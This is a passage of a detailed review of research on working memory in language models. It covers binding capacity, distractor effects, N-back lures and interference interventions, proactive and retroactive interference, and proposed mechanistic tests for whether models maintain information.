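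Both limits apply to a single layer, while language models have dozens. Sanford and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that adding layers would not solve the three-number problem. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), most results of this kind cover only one layer, although other researchers have since extended some to several. The limits also concern m, the size of a head's queries and keys, which is far smaller than the width of the residual stream.

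### A test of binding capacity

In theory, then, models can handle many more pairs than people can. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many they handle in practice. Each text lists K pairs, each an entity and its assigned one-word task. The pairs are followed by D tokens of unrelated distractor text and then a question about the task of one randomly chosen entity. The model is correct if it scores the right word above all the others in a fixed set of possible tasks. Guessing from this set gives an accuracy of 0.04.

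The researchers tested 30 open models from ten families, with up to 12 billion parameters. Their capacity statistic, k*, is the smallest number of pairs, K, at which a model's accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with one pair. If chance is 0.04 and a model scores 0.94 with one pair, k* is the smallest K at which its accuracy is below (0.94 + 0.04)/2 = 0.49.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this definition uses a threshold to reduce accuracy to a single number, which can make a smooth decline as K grows look like a sudden breakdown. The number is also meaningless if the model can't do the task with one pair. Pythia-70M's accuracy with one pair was 0.070, barely above chance, so small fluctuations could cross its midpoint of 0.055. The researchers excluded this model, which reduced the ratio of the highest capacity to the lowest from 12 to 8 (a range of 3 to 24).

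The upper end of this range, 24, is the largest number of entities in the test. Three models (OLMo-1-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and OPT-6.7B) reached it, so their real capacity could be higher.

Low values of k* also need caution, because a model can reach a k* of 3 with little or no binding. Suppose it retains which tasks are in the list, but not who has which. If it chooses a listed task at random, it will score 0.50 with two pairs and 0.33 with three, so with the midpoint of 0.49 from the example above, its k* would be 3. The models with low k* do seem to do more than guess from the list, because four of them still scored 0.27 to 0.38 with eight pairs, where guessing would give 0.125.

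| Models | Capacity k* |
|---|---|
| Older training methods (before 2023), median of 17 models | 3 |
| Newer training methods, median of 12 models | 16 |
| Pythia with 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |
| OLMo-2-7B before and after three stages of further training | 16 at every stage |

The gap between older and newer methods remained when the researchers treated each model family as a single unit, so it isn't due only to families with many models. But the groups overlap and also differ in training data, architecture and much else, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

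### Capacity and model size

Because k* can only take certain values, Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured full accuracy curves for 12 models with up to three billion parameters, using as many as 64 pairs. They first rescaled the accuracy p(K) so that 1 stands for the model's accuracy with one pair and 0 for chance:

r(K) = (p(K) − 0.04) / (p(1) − 0.04)

They then fitted a smooth curve and took K₅₀, the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. For 11 of the models, K₅₀ grew with the number of parameters N as

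K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

Doubling the number of parameters multiplied capacity by about 1.8. The twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, was still above the halfway mark at 64 pairs. The researchers found this relationship between parameter count and capacity after seeing the data and say it needs an independent test. The 11 models come from only four families, and exponents from 0.67 to 1.25 fit the data.

This seems to contradict the Pythia results, where capacity barely changed over a 29-fold increase in size. The two measurements cover different models at different resolutions, and they sometimes disagree. For example, the three GPT-2 models have a k* of 3 in the broad test but fell below the minimum accuracy for one pair in the second measurement. Among the 11 models, the difference between older and newer training methods also disappeared after controlling for size, but only three of those models were new.

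K₅₀ is also a poor measure of reliability, because at that point the model has already lost half its advantage over chance. If an action depends on five pairs and the model recalls each one correctly 90% of the time, it will recall all five correctly between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together.

### Distractor text

Ravulapalli and Chadha next tested eight models on lists of eight pairs, with increasing amounts of distractor text between the list and the question. Without distractor text, accuracy ranged from 0.27 to 0.96 across the models. With 256 tokens of it, accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. Models with high capacity did not consistently hold up better, so a model can recall many pairs in a short text and still fail to recall them after a few paragraphs of filler.

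Even with a single pair to recall, 256 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by a median of 0.137 across the 12 models with full curves, with losses ranging from 0.016 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.538 in Pythia-410M. A limit on the number of pairs a model can hold cannot explain these losses.

The effect of filler on capacity is also hard to state because it depends on which baseline accuracy is used. Suppose a model's accuracy with one pair falls from 0.94 to 0.74 when filler is present. The halfway mark is 0.49 if measured against the original accuracy and 0.39 if measured against the reduced accuracy, and the model reaches the lower mark only with more pairs. In the data, the median model kept 54% of its capacity by the first method and 96% by the second. Much of the apparent loss of capacity may therefore be a general loss of accuracy that affects one pair as much as many, though the researchers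 say the data do not prove this.

The distractor text is unrelated to the pairs, unlike in a test where later statements give the same entity a new value that competes with the old one. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the number of pairs from that of the list's length, since more pairs always mean more text.

### Whether width sets the limit

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a link between capacity and how a model arranges its vectors. Across 29 models, k* was higher when the vectors at the entities' names spread over more dimensions (a correlation of 0.64) and lower when they overlapped more (−0.52), as the noise estimate would predict. But models from the same family are not independent cases, and the researchers no longer have the code for these measurements, so they can't confirm which token the vectors came from.

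A more careful measurement on eight models excluded the part of each vector that encodes its place in the list. The remaining overlap was small, but about as large as that of random vectors in 110 to 170 dimensions, so the names don't use the full width of the residual stream. This overlap did not explain the errors. In seven models, a pair's place in the list predicted fairly well whether the model would get it wrong, and adding the overlap improved the prediction by less than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a model named a wrong task, that task belonged to the entity with the most similar vector no more often than expected by chance. These results fit a blurred code for list order better than an overfull vector.

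Accuracy alone can't show where the information gets lost. Let s be the probability that the model still has the pair in a usable form and a the probability that it finds the pair when the question comes. If it guesses whenever either step fails, its accuracy is

p = 0.04 + 0.96 × s × a

A model scores 0.52 whether it keeps half the pairs and always retrieves them (s = 0.5, a = 1) or keeps every pair and retrieves only half of them (s = 1, a = 0.5). Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that their curves can't separate storage from access.

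Training may also contribute to the capacity limit. A five-million-parameter network trained directly on the task learned about 3.7 pairs, which shows that even a very small transformer can learn to bind several. The formula for pretrained models would predict 0.14 pairs, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because they measure different things and the formula makes no sense below one pair. In successful training runs, learning twice as many pairs took about four to six times as many steps, which would fit a limit that comes partly from the difficulty of learning.

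None of these experiments ties a limit on what a model can recall to the width of its residual stream. Larger models in a family usually have wider streams, but they also have more layers, heads and neurons, so the growth of K₅₀ with parameters doesn't show the effect of width alone. The Pythia models get wider without a steady gain in capacity, and models with similar widths differ by a factor of four in how much text they can recover from one vector. The toy experiment with coin tosses varied width directly, but it measured how much useless information the model lost, not the mistakes it made.

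A direct test would be to train models that differ only in width, with the same attention head size, number of layers and training data. If width is the bottleneck, the wider models should recall more pairs, and erasing unrelated information from the residual stream of a narrow model should improve its recall.

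## Interference when several items compete

Researchers have a better chance of telling whether a model has lost information or is not using it with the N-back task than with lists of pairs, because they know at every step which earlier item the model needs and which could mislead it.

### Lures and sensitivity

In a 2-back task, the participant decides whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. In the sequence r, t, k, r, the correct answer at the last letter is "no match", because the letter two places back is t. The r three places back is a lure, because it matches the current letter but is at the wrong distance. Someone who answers "match" has remembered the earlier r but mistaken its position.

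Percentages of correct answers can be misleading in this task. In a typical test, 8 of 24 letters are matches, so a model that never answers "match" is right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore use two rates. The hit rate is the share of matches that get the answer "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that wrongly get it. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

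The function z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for matches and another for non-matches, and that the model answers "match" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, regardless of the threshold.

For example, a hit rate of 0.80 with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A more cautious model with rates of 0.50 and 0.05 gives 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64, so the two are about equally good at telling matches from non-matches. If both rates are 0.10, d′ is zero, although the model is still right 63% of the time.

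### A capacity limit or the wrong task

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time. Its d′ fell steeply from 1-back to 3-back, where it was close to 1. They had chosen a d′ of about 1 as the sign of a model's capacity limit, so they put the limit at about three and called it strikingly similar to that of people. GPT-4 did far better, but the researchers did not test it beyond 3-back.

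The number three depends on the chosen threshold and on the material. When the items were positions of an X in a grid, GPT-3.5 did better with larger grids. Gong and colleagues think larger grids may reduce interference between items.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised the more basic objection that a model that gets 2-back wrong may be doing 1-back instead. To test this, they used the same sequences but had each model write down the earlier letter before judging whether it matched the current one. The table shows how often four of their eight models wrote the right letter.

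| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Qwen consistently gave the letter one place back, even after seeing a complete solved example of 2-back. In a separate test with short practice sequences and corrections, it never got two in a row right in ten attempts. A person who made such regular mistakes would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Gemma began with the right task but drifted to 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it became more likely to continue giving them, so the model's own errors probably reinforce the drift.

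Llama did not show this problem. In 10-back it still wrote the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% when the prompt first worked through every level from 1-back to 10-back. This is far beyond what people can usually do, but the answer format helps, because once the model has written the earlier letter, it only has to compare two letters that are almost next to each other. A model that must answer immediately has to find the earlier letter and compare it without writing anything down.

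Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain every decline, though. In the 2026 study of 15 models, Gong showed each model the correct answers to all earlier letters, so it could not build on its own mistakes. Gong also checked which k-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the assigned one in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and N, all in small models at 4-back or above. Performance still fell, from a median d′ of 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back and 0.52 in 6-back.

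### Two explanations for the decline

One explanation is that attention can't pick out the right position precisely enough. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained 50 small transformers on the N-back task for each value of N, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. During training, attention concentrated on the position N places back, and accuracy rose with it. But networks trained on a larger N had lower final accuracy and more dispersed attention.

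The researchers measured dispersion by entropy, which for the attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on at one position is

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

Attention entropy is 0 if one position gets all the weight, 0.69 if two positions share it equally, and 1.39 if four do. Total entropy rose with N as accuracy fell. This is only a correlation, since both changed with the difficulty of the task. Most networks with more heads or layers got above 95% accuracy at every N tested, so the result may not apply to larger models.

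The other explanation is that the model finds the item but the content of other items disturbs the decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a two-layer transformer can learn working-memory tasks perfectly, while pretrained language models still fail them. They report that pretrained models encode several items in entangled representations instead of copying only the one they need. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance.

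*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* gives a general reason to take this second explanation seriously. Even a system that stores everything perfectly may be strongly limited if items interfere with one another when it manipulates them.

Both explanations predict false alarms to lures. If attention is blurred, some of it lands on the lure next to the target. If the content of other items leaks into the decision, the lure's letter can leak in too. But they differ in what should happen inside the model:

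| | Imprecise attention | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when the model is wrong | Off the target | On the target |
| Information needed for the right answer | Possibly missing | Present |
| More helpful change | Sharpen attention | Remove the other items' content |

### Where attention goes on errors

Gong tested these predictions on models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction and three solved sequences, then a test sequence with four lures. In the 2-back task, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

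Gong again checked whether each model's five most important heads gave the target's line of text at least as much attention as the lines on either side. This check mattered most for misses, where the letters matched but the model answered "no match". In the median model, a neighbouring line got more attention than the target's on only 16% of misses in 2-back, 7% in 3-back and 8% in 4-back.

A classifier was trained to read the answer from these heads' outputs. In many of the remaining misses, it read the wrong answer even though attention was on the right line. In many others, it read the right answer, but later layers lost it.

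The claim that attention is on the target on most misses holds for most of the models but not for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. Its attention was off the target on 68% of misses in 2-back and 51% in 3-back, which the medians obscure. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 45% in 3-back. GPT-2 Large also had high figures, but Gong left it out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines. Larger models use more heads for the task, so five heads may not show where the model as a whole attends.

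The amount of attention on the target is also a poor predictor of performance across models. In Hu and Lewis's study, the best head of Qwen 2 72B gave the right letter 72% of its attention on average. In Llama 3.1 70B, which did better on the task, no head gave the right letter more than 9%.

False alarms to lures look very different from misses. On 91% to 96% of them, a neighbouring line, typically the one with the lure, received more attention than the target. Heads that attend to copies of the current letter would be expected to do this, since on a lure trial the copy is at the wrong distance. Attention in these cases is concentrated on the wrong line. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that the copy is one place too near or too far.

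### Information that the model has but does not use

The residual stream at the current letter does contain this information about distance. Gong trained linear probes to tell true matches from lures and compared them with the models' preference for "match". The score in the first two rows below is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen lure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All figures are medians, and the probe scores are from the best of nine depths.

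| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Model's false alarms that the probe recognised as lures | 95% | 86% |

The probe performed at chance on the input vector, which encodes only the current letter. The model's layers therefore compute whether the matching letter was at the right distance. This information is clearest in the middle layers and fades towards the output. In the GPT-2 models, part of it is lost by the last layer in the 3-back task.

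The probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of this distinction, while the model has only a short prompt to indicate that the distinction matters. The gap between them shows that the model fails to use available information in its answer, but not why. Tang and colleagues also read a remove tag at a box's label that the model did not use.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

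Gong next tested which changes to the models' activations would improve their answers. To sharpen attention, Gong divided the top three heads' attention scores by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax. A target that scores 1 point above its only competitor normally gets 73% of the attention weight. With τ = 0.67, the gap grows to about 1.5 points and the target gets 82%.

To weaken distractor content, Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters in the task. The differences between these averages span a 19-dimensional subspace that encodes letter identity. In every layer, Gong then halved the activations' component in this subspace for every earlier item except the target. The model still had access to the distractors' positions but had weaker information about their letters.

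The table gives median changes in d′. The main comparisons cover 43 combinations of model and N (2-back to 4-back), and some other comparisons cover fewer.

| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (τ = 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads (τ = 2) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of it | +0.46 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
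| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

Removing half of the distractor content helped in 42 of the 43 combinations. The random-subspace control shows that the gain doesn't come from weakening the activations in general. Sharpening every head at once, with a temperature below 1, gave the best result in only two of 30 combinations, while some flattening was best in 19.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the median hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. The d′ calculated from these medians rises from 1.62 to 2.30, and the drop in false alarms accounts for about 0.60 of that increase.

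A simple model of the decision explains why removing distractors can help so much. Let S be the difference that the target makes between matches and non-matches, and let β be the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. The distractors also add noise with standard deviation σ_D, and everything else adds noise with standard deviation σ_z. Removing a fraction α of the distractor content then gives

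d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

With invented values of S = 2, β = −0.5, σ_D = 0.8 and σ_z = 0.6, d′ starts at 1.5/1.0 = 1.5. Removing half of the distractor content raises it to 1.75/0.72 = 2.43, because the bias and the noise both shrink. The formula also predicts that removing all of it would help even more, but it did not. Gong has no explanation for this.

The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-14B, whose attention was off the target on misses more often than that of any other model except GPT-2 Large. Its d′ in 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its normal score in 2-back. Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes one direction at the answer positions. It added 0.11, about a fifth as much, though Gong tested it on fewer models and loads.

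These results are strong evidence that the letters of other items cause errors, but weaker evidence about the step at which this happens. The researcher must know the target to perform the erasure, so the erasure does part of the selection that the model would otherwise have to do. It also changes the residual stream, from which heads compute both keys and values. If a head's query matches the current letter, the erasure would weaken its match with the lure, so it may change where the head attends as well as what information it copies. Removing the letters from the values alone would separate these two effects.

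Sharpening has a similar limitation. It makes a blurred head more precise, but it can't redirect a head whose query matches the wrong item. On a lure trial, it may even give the lure more weight. Gong's experiment therefore counts against blurred attention as the main cause. It doesn't separate how much of the problem with lures comes from failing to select by position and how much comes from misreading the selected item.

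All of this evidence comes from letters in one artificial format and from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Gong warns that the account of individual heads may not hold for larger models.

### Why a second layer helps

Gong also examined the one-layer networks for which Gong and Zhang had proposed the precision account. Such a network outputs a weighted average of values, one for each letter. If the weights are fixed, it can't test whether two letters are the same. Suppose it combines the current letter x with the earlier letter y:

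score(x, y) = w₁u(x) + w₂u(y)

For two letters A and B, it follows that

score(A, A) + score(B, B) = score(A, B) + score(B, A)

Both matches on the left must score above the network's threshold, and both non-matches on the right must score below it. The two sides then cannot be equal, so no choice of weights or values works. Even perfectly precise attention to the correct position doesn't help. When Gong fixed the attention of trained networks on the current letter and the target, their d′ fell to almost zero.

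A one-layer network can do the N-back task only by changing where it attends when letters match. Its performance declined as N increased, with d′ falling from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. But how sharply its attention separated the target's position from neighbouring positions did not predict d′ or false alarms to lures. Even in these networks, the decline seems to depend more on how attention responds to content than on how precisely it encodes position.

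With two layers, the first can copy the earlier letter to the current position and the second can compare the two letters. Two-layer networks with a suitable position code reached a d′ between 4.5 and 7.2 for every N, and the decline disappeared. They failed with no position code or with one that only favours nearby items. Pretrained models have many more than two layers, so the N-back limit isn't inherent in their design, but they have not learned to use this solution reliably.

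### Old values that block new ones

In the N-back task, the misleading item is one that appeared the wrong number of steps back, while in records that change over time, it is an earlier value of the same variable. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for older information impairing memory for newer information. It affects people's memory for words and, as Hartshorne (2008) notes in *Visual working memory capacity and proactive interference*, also for visual material.

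In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun gave models a stream of categories and values, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". The stream had 46 categories in mixed order, and each received between 3 and 400 values. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per category, so going from 10 values to 20 would lower accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200.

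With fewer values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. As the number of values grew, models also gave much older values, and eventually many that had never appeared in the text.

More values also make the text longer. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Neither length nor old values alone can explain the failures, because the model succeeded with two categories in a stream of the same length, and each of those categories had at least 125 values. The number of categories the model has to report at once seems to matter a lot.

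Telling the model to forget earlier values had little effect. Instructions to forget those of individual categories improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 values per category, and the wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange in the middle of the stream helped more. In it, a user asks for the current values, an assistant replies with invented ones, and the user starts a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. Models can thus discount old text when its layout marks a task as finished.

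### First values and latest values

The opposite effect is retroactive interference, in which newer information impairs memory for older information. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both effects with the same sequences by asking for either the first or the latest value in each of 46 categories. Across the 39 models with complete results, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions when each category had three values. With 300 values per category, it fell to 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. Every model scored higher overall on first values.

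Chattaraj and Raj think the two effects have different mechanisms. The scores for first and latest values correlated only weakly across models (0.21), and larger models were better at recalling first values but not significantly better at latest ones. When models failed to recall the first value, they most often gave no value (51% of errors), whereas when they failed to recall the latest, they most often gave an older value from the same category (56%).

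Several things weaken this argument. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates, and the study lists GPT-5 and its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, with the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Some scores are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score for first values, although at 300 values per category GPT-5 was right 38% of the time and o1 was right 100% of the time. The researchers accept that a single process with two bottlenecks could produce the results.

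The layout of the text may also favour first values. Each sequence opens with one pair for every category, so the first values are together at the start, while the latest values are scattered among the updates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models represent the start of a list particularly clearly. The advantage for first values may therefore reflect how easy they are to find as well as the direction of interference.

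The two studies of changing values disagree on some points. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference from old values better. Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship with size, and suggest the results differ because they tested a greater variety of architectures. Invented values were common under heavy interference in the first study but made up less than 1% of errors in the second. Values borrowed from other categories were almost as rare in the second study, so this discrepancy probably isn't due to how the studies classified errors.

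### Whether similar errors have a similar cause

Models resemble people in some respects and differ in others:

| Situation | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| N increases in the N-back task | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| A lure appears | More false alarms | More false alarms |
| Old values accumulate | Accuracy usually levels off | Accuracy keeps falling |
| An instruction says to forget old values | It helps | It hardly helps |
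| New and old values compete | New ones usually do more harm | Old ones do more harm |

The last three comparisons rely on earlier human experiments with different materials, and the result in the last row varies between human experiments. Nobody could keep 46 changing values in mind, so these comparisons concern the pattern of errors, not the level of performance.

The similarities are real, but N-back performance can fall for several reasons, which the curves alone may not distinguish. Gemma's performance fell because it drifted to an easier task. One-layer transformers declined because they could compare letters only through how they distributed attention. Gong also trained recurrent networks, which carry a vector of fixed size from one letter to the next instead of looking back. One type (LSTM) solved every N with 512 numbers in this vector, but with 32 numbers its d′ fell from 8.2 to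 1.8, so its limit depended on storage.

Errors on lures rule out some explanations but fit both blurred attention and interference. Gong's interventions are more informative because they test what happens inside the model. They make interference from other items the best-supported explanation for pretrained models, and it is also a leading explanation for people. Research on sentence reading is consistent with this. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, Timkey and Linzen describe earlier work by Ryu and Lewis in which attention patterns in some GPT-2 heads fitted a theory of human memory that predicts interference between similar items.

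"Interference" can refer to different mechanisms. In the network that Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues built to model human memory, neighbouring items intrude because the markers for their positions overlap. In the language models, a probe could distinguish right from wrong distances almost perfectly, and the errors arose because the models made little use of that information when answering. Researchers can't yet check whether the same is true of people who fall for a lure, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether they retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one.

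## Tests that would justify the name working memory

A person and a language model can both mistake a lure for a match in the N-back task without having the same kind of memory. To decide whether a model's mechanism should be called working memory, researchers first have to say which features of human working memory are essential. They disagree about this, so they also disagree about which experiments count as evidence.

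### Three positions

On the broadest view, a system has working memory if it keeps information available for a current task and uses it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, describes the context window as the main carrier of a language model's working memory and the key-value cache as its implementation. The best argument for this view is that psychologists define working memory by what it does. The definition by Cowan, Bao and colleagues, for instance, does not specify how information is stored.

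*Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) goes further and argues that human and model memory do not differ fundamentally in function, because in both cases we can confirm a memory only by asking a question. But asking for the capital of Thailand also confirms a memory, and a model keeps that memory in its weights, so the argument doesn't distinguish working memory from other kinds. Access to the context is also a weak requirement, since a program that searches a text file for the name Bob would meet it.

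A stricter view requires active maintenance in a limited store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes working memory as selecting, maintaining and transforming information under limited resources, whereas the standard context window is mainly a passive buffer that a model can only read. A model doesn't have to maintain Bob's country, because it can look back at the sentence. The survey adds that models lack explicit mechanisms for selecting what to keep. This doesn't rule out learned mechanisms, since the small transformers studied by Soni and colleagues learned to select what to keep.

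People also may not always keep items active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions activity-silent accounts of working memory, in which the brain can hold an item in short-lived changes to the connections between neurons and reactivate it when a cue arrives. If these accounts are right, requiring continuous activity would exclude part of human working memory too.

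The remaining position is that attention over past text is cue-based or episodic retrieval, in which a cue such as the name Bob finds a stored record. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, make the best argument for this, although their theory covers memory in general and applying it to this dispute is an inference. They propose that the brain, like a transformer, separates the keys used to find memories from the values that hold their content. They also argue that retrieval is the main limit on memory, since there is no decisive evidence that people permanently lose stored memories. This describes a transformer well, because its cache keeps every token and many of its errors come from finding or using the wrong one.

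In the simplest memory of this kind, each item n adds the product of its key and value to a matrix M, which a query q then reads:

M = Σ kₙᵀvₙ

output = qM = Σ (q·kₙ)vₙ

The last expression is attention without the softmax. A fixed-size store, updated with each new item, therefore gives the same output as a growing list that the model searches. With the softmax, a fixed-size store can only approximate the list. At least without the softmax, nobody could tell from the outputs whether a system updates a store or searches a list.

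A language model that finds items by cues could still have working memory, since the network that Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues built to model human working memory also finds items this way. A better reason to call a language model's memory episodic would be that it keeps the whole history and has no small, current set of items in which new values replace old ones.

### Why one task is not enough

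Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what researchers say it measures. Psychologists infer working memory in people from many tasks, not from the N-back task alone, and they assume a shared ability partly because scores on these tasks correlate. A person can also get some N-back answers right because a letter feels recent, without knowing its position in the sequence.

Gong and colleagues (2024) presented their study as the first empirical analysis of language models' working memory capacity, but they used only versions of the N-back task. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that such tests often fail to distinguish between maintaining an item and retrieving it from the context.

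A test can also fail to measure in models what it measures in people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), nine models scored close to the maximum on human memory tasks. To reproduce the human limit, the researchers had to add a separate memory module that held about four chunks and let the model answer only from it.

A model can produce human-like results without a human-like mechanism. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports similarities between a model's memory and human memory, but argues that the model learned them from the statistics of its training text rather than getting them from its architecture. People wrote that text, so it may carry traces of how their memory works.

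### Seven tests

Several tests that examine the mechanism would give better grounds for the name than a high score on one task.

| Test | Design | Control | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal use | Exchange one stored item for another inside the model | A random change of the same size | The answer does not switch to the new item |
| Generalization | Repeat the exchange with invented names and new pairings | Familiar names and pairings | The exchange works only on familiar material |
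| Maintenance | Block later attention to the words that state a fact | Block equally many other words | The model loses this fact but keeps others |
| Replacement | Change a value without writing the new one, then block attention to the old one | Ask about the change itself | The model can report the change but not the new value |
| Selective storage and readout | Exchange keys between "remember" and "ignore" texts, and queries between questions | Exchange them between texts with the same instruction and question | The exchanges do not affect which item the model finds |
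| Capacity limit with a located cause | Add items at constant text length, then repair storage and retrieval separately | Repair an item that the question does not need | The limit disappears with clearer instructions, or no repair helps |
| Reuse across tasks | Find the important components in one task and disable them in another | Disable equally many others in the same layers | The second task suffers no more than in the control |

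The designs for causal use and generalization follow experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Soni and colleagues. The other five are proposals for pretrained models, but they use existing methods such as patching and ablation.

To test replacement, suppose a text says that Bob has four coins and then finds three more. The total, seven, is not in the text. A model that works out the total while reading about the three coins can still answer after losing access to the word "four", but a model that leaves the addition until the question should fail.

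The model could also answer correctly despite the blocking by copying "four" into the second sentence and doing the addition later. To check this, a researcher could replace the activations at the end of that sentence with those from a text with five coins and two more. The model will still answer seven if the new activations contain the total, but if they contain only the starting number, it will add three to five and answer eight.

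A test of selective storage must account for the order of the text. An instruction to ignore fruit can change how the model stores the word "apple" only if it comes before the word, because later text cannot alter the word's keys and values and can affect only readout. One test is to copy the keys for "apple" from a text with the "ignore" instruction into a text with an instruction to remember everything. If the copied keys make the word harder for the model to retrieve, the "ignore" instruction changed what the model stored.

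To find where a capacity limit arises, a researcher could compare a list of 20 pairs with a list of three pairs padded with filler to the same length. If copying the needed pair's keys and values from the three-pair list into the 20-pair list restores the answer, that points to a storage failure, and if copying the query restores it, that points to a retrieval failure. If neither works, the researcher can test for interference by removing the other items' content, as Gong did. The needed pair should be in the same position in both lists, because the model's code for order also affects how well it finds the pair.

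People's scores on different working memory tests correlate, and the counterpart in a model is the reuse of the same components across tasks. If a model tracks the contents of boxes with one set of attention heads and the letters in an N-back task with an unrelated set, it may have two useful skills, but there would be little reason to give them a common name.

People who hold different positions will weight these tests differently. Someone who thinks function is enough can do without the maintenance test, and perhaps without a capacity limit, but someone who requires an active store can't. A supporter of the retrieval view would expect models to show causal use but fail the maintenance test, so that test needs the most careful design.

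### The maintenance test step by step

Suppose a text says that Bob lives in Thailand, continues with 50 tokens about the weather, and then asks which city Bob lives in. The researcher lets the model read the fact and picks a cut-off point in the weather text. From there on, no token may attend to the words "Bob lives in Thailand". In every layer and head,

aᵢⱼ = 0 for each position i after the cut-off and each position j in the fact

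The researcher does this by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the other weights still sum to one.

If the cut-off comes directly after the fact, no later token has access to it and the model can only guess, which makes this a useful check that the blocking works. With a later cut-off, the tokens in between can copy the fact. If the model then fails, it probably relies on looking up the original words. If it still answers Bangkok, those tokens must contain a copy, perhaps at the full stop after the fact.

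A model that carries a copy of a fact forward is not necessarily maintaining it actively. It may have copied the fact once and then looked up the copy when the question came, which is still renewed lookup, but from a different position in the cache.

A stricter version lets each token after the fact attend only to itself and the nine tokens before it. The fact can reach the question only if the tokens in between keep passing it on. Each step takes at least one layer, because information in the cache cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one. In a model with 32 layers, the fact can therefore travel at most 32 × 9 = 288 tokens. A standard transformer can't keep refreshing an item indefinitely without writing it down, whereas a person can silently repeat a name.

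| What the model can consult when it answers | If it answers correctly | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fact and the weather text | It can do the task | The test cannot start |
| The weather text only | A copy exists outside the original words | It probably needs the original words |
| Only nearby tokens, at every step | Tokens have passed the fact on | It shows no sign of continuous maintenance |

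The test needs several controls:

- Blocking the same number of weather tokens should leave the answer unchanged.
- The model should still be able to answer a question about Alice and France, whose words remain accessible in the first version of the test.
- The pairings should be random, so that general knowledge does not help.
- The fact should not be at the very start of the text, because blocking the first token could disrupt the many heads that attend to it by default.

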